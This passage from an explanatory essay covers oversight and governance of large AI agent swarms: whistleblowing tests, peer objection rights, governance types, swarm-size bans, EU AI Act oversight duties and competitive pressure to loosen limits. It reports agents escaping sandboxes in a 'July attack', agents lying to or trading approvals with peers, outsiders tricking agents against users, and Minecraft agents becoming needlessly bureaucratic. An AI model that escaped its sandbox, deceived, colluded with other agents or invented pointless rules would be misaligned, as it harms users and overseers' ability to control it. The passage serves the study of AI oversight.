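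Having many agents makes it more likely that at least one will report an attack. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 99.8%. But as with critics of a plan, adding copies that nearly always make the same decision barely helps.

An owner can easily test whether agents report violations by giving them a reporting tool, staging a violation and counting the reports. Too many reports would also be a problem. If each of 10,000 agents made one mistaken report every 100 days, staff would receive 100 a day, and checking them at five minutes each would take one person about a full working day. Competing agents might also report each other to gain an advantage, so a report should lead to an investigation, not automatic punishment.

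Good results with current models might not last. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI model that read the transcripts for his team, but Mother Jones reports that he thinks this will probably change with future models. Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not persist. An owner would therefore have to repeat the whistleblowing test with every new model.

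### Institutions that reach beyond one company

Ben Bariach and Harry Law, who used the example of fishing boats to show how rule-breaking spreads when it is profitable, call for attention to the environment that agents share as well as to each model. Shared institutions could include a register that shows who owns an agent, a marketplace that expels cheats, or a body that settles disputes. These institutions would matter most in open populations, where no owner can impose rules on everyone.

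Rules also have drawbacks, especially when agents write their own. Researchers from Olam Labs and the start-up investor Y Combinator told 50 agents to build a thriving civilisation in the game Minecraft within three hours. After zombies killed many of them on the first night, the agents became cautious and bureaucratic. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. A game is weak evidence of how agents would behave in a company, but the researchers said they had seen similar patterns in coding agents.

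Reid and colleagues ask who can enforce a rule. They distinguish three kinds of deployment by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

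Suppose a sales agent lies to another agent about what it has in stock. If both belong to the same company, the company can take away the seller's permissions. In a marketplace with agreed rules, the victim's owner can't do that, but the marketplace can suspend the seller. On the open internet, the victim's owner can refuse to deal with the seller again, but it may come back under another name. A reliable way to identify agents is therefore essential outside a company, though companies might find it merely useful internally.

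For open environments, Reid and colleagues consider two approaches. An organisation can lock down what its agent is able to do, or it can let a general-purpose agent take part and rely on governance that many parties share. Locking down is the safer choice for now, because the owner can do it alone. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* warns that outsiders might trick agents trained to collaborate into working against their own users. Locking down also protects against this, because an agent that can't sign a contract or reveal a password can't be tricked into doing so.

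Some risks are beyond any single organisation's control. If a thousand companies' purchasing agents all respond to the same rumour and cause a shortage, none of those companies can prevent it by controlling its own agent. Reid and colleagues aim to identify such gaps in control for policymakers, but leave the choice of policy to them.

### Outlawing large swarms

Davenport would avoid most of this by outlawing large swarms, because people can keep track of only a small group, perhaps fewer than ten agents. Like DeepMind's researchers, he starts from the principle that common governance depends on easy monitoring. They hope that agents will monitor one another, while he thinks people have to do it and can't if there are too many agents. He lists other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, at the code-sharing site RubyGems, a German programming site and Australian government websites.

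A ban might sacrifice less than it seems to. On one of Anthropic's tests, smaller groups caught up with 100 agents when they had more time. If Toby Ord's estimates of diminishing returns held at this scale, ten agents would take about 32 to 126 times as long as ten thousand. The 88-hour Navier–Stokes run would then have taken four to fifteen months, which isn't long for a problem that had been open for ninety years. Such a slowdown would matter much more to a company defending itself against a fast cyberattack.

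Defining a swarm is the difficult part. OpenAI launched the July agents to work separately, so it could have said in good faith that it was not running one. A limit on all the agents a company runs at once would have covered them, but it would also stop the company from giving ten thousand customers one agent each. A better rule might limit how many agents can reach one another. Ten thousand connected agents can form about 50 million pairs, but the same agents in 1,000 separate groups of ten can form only 45,000. Inspectors would have to check that the groups were really separate, since OpenAI wrongly believed that its sandboxes were.

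Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would limit agents' autonomy instead of their number. They argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users give up more control. Their limit would rule out a single agent that acts without any human constraint, which Davenport's would allow, but it might permit a swarm of a thousand agents that has to wait for approval. The July attack gives reasons to worry about both autonomy and numbers, since a lone agent tried to leave its sandbox in May, and hundreds working together did far more damage.

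A ban also works only if there is someone to obey it. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts swarms that pay for their own computing power and have no human owner. A government could enforce a ban on such swarms only through the companies that rent out computers. AI companies run the swarms of 2026 on machines they control, so a size limit on those swarms is at least possible to enforce.

### What European law requires

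Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, so nobody has to comply yet. The duties will cover safety components of certain regulated products, as well as uses in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Many agents fall outside these categories, and others are hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%.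 The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the July tests.

Suppose a company uses 200 agents to rank job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk. If each agent counts as a system, the company might show that a person can read and stop each one, even though nobody can explain the ranking their exchanges produce. If the whole group counts as the system, the duty is much more useful but much harder to meet. Someone must understand the group's behaviour in time to correct it, and be able to stop all 200 agents without leaving applications half processed.

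Gardhouse and colleagues call the Act's assumptions about this naive. People may not be able to follow agents in real time, and an irreversible action leaves no safe state to return to. They also find a gap in the Act. Companies that sell these systems must design and explain oversight measures, but the Act doesn't clearly require companies that use the systems to put those measures in place. It does require them to assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise.

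A separate, voluntary code of practice covers the developers of the underlying models. It has been signed by 24 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. The code lists loss of control as a risk to manage. It mentions safeguards such as ways to identify agents and rules for how they communicate, but doesn't require any of them.

Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares the Act with bank regulation before the financial crisis, when regulators examined individual banks and missed the system they formed. It also points out that liability rules depend on identifying one actor, one action and one harm, which is hard when the cause lies in thousands of exchanges. Legislators could fix part of this by making the company that runs a swarm liable for what the group does, whichever agent did it, but that wouldn't settle cases where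 the agents belong to different companies.

### Why limits loosen

Even good limits may not last if they make a swarm slower than a competitor's. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents are valuable because they work without people, and that oversight can undermine this value.

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If both limit their swarms or both loosen the limits, they split the market evenly. If only one loosens its limits, that company takes 70 because its agents are faster. Accidents cost a company that loosens its limits an average of 10. The table shows what one company earns.

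| | Rival keeps its limits | Rival loosens its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its limits | 50 | 30 |
| Company loosens its limits | 60 | 40 |

The company earns 10 more by loosening its limits, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both companies loosen their limits even if neither is reckless. They earn 40 each, but would have earned 50 each if both had kept their limits.

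The result depends on who pays for accidents. In this example, a company would keep its limits if accidents cost it more than 20. The harm often falls on somebody else, as it did on Hugging Face in July, so strict liability could change the outcome without any rule about swarms. A fine of more than 10 for loosening the limits would have the same effect if an inspector could always detect the change. An agreement between the companies would be less reliable, because each would still earn more by breaking it.

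Limits can also loosen through many small decisions. Social Europe argues that each task a company hands over to agents may be a rational choice, but that together these choices separate formal authority from real control. If a company gave each supervisor 20% more agents every quarter, the number per supervisor would more than quadruple in two years without any single meeting having approved an increase of that size.

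Companies do sometimes become more cautious. OpenAI said after the July attack that it had slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring, according to Mother Jones. But War on the Rocks warns that the industry's calls for a slower pace may turn into "performative restraint", because the companies still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. A company can easily loosen a limit that outsiders can't see when a competitor is ahead and the last accident is no longer recent.

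### How many agents have to cooperate

The proposals differ in how much they ask of the agents, and an owner should know this before relying on one.

| Control | Agents that must cooperate |
|---|---|
| Spending caps, permissions, expiry and size limits | None |
| Monitored channels | Those whose messages matter most |
| Whistleblowing | At least one that knows what is happening |
| Peer review | The reviewer of each piece of work |
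| Civic reminders and rules that agents enforce themselves | Nearly all |

The controls that need no cooperation, including the shutdown controls, still depend on people to build them properly and on the owner to leave them in place when they cost money. These controls also work only on things that software can measure, such as a payment or a login. Software can't easily tell whether a sensible-looking change to a program is a mistake, and in a large swarm much of that judgment has to come from other agents.

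An owner can use peers' judgment without depending on it by letting them object but not grant permission. A peer's report could pause a payment, for example, but no number of approvals could raise the spending cap. If the agents stopped reporting or started trading approvals, the owner would lose warnings, but the cap would still hold. Mistaken objections would delay some good changes. If ten peers can each block a change, and each independently objects to 2% of good ones, about 18% of good changes will have to wait for a person.
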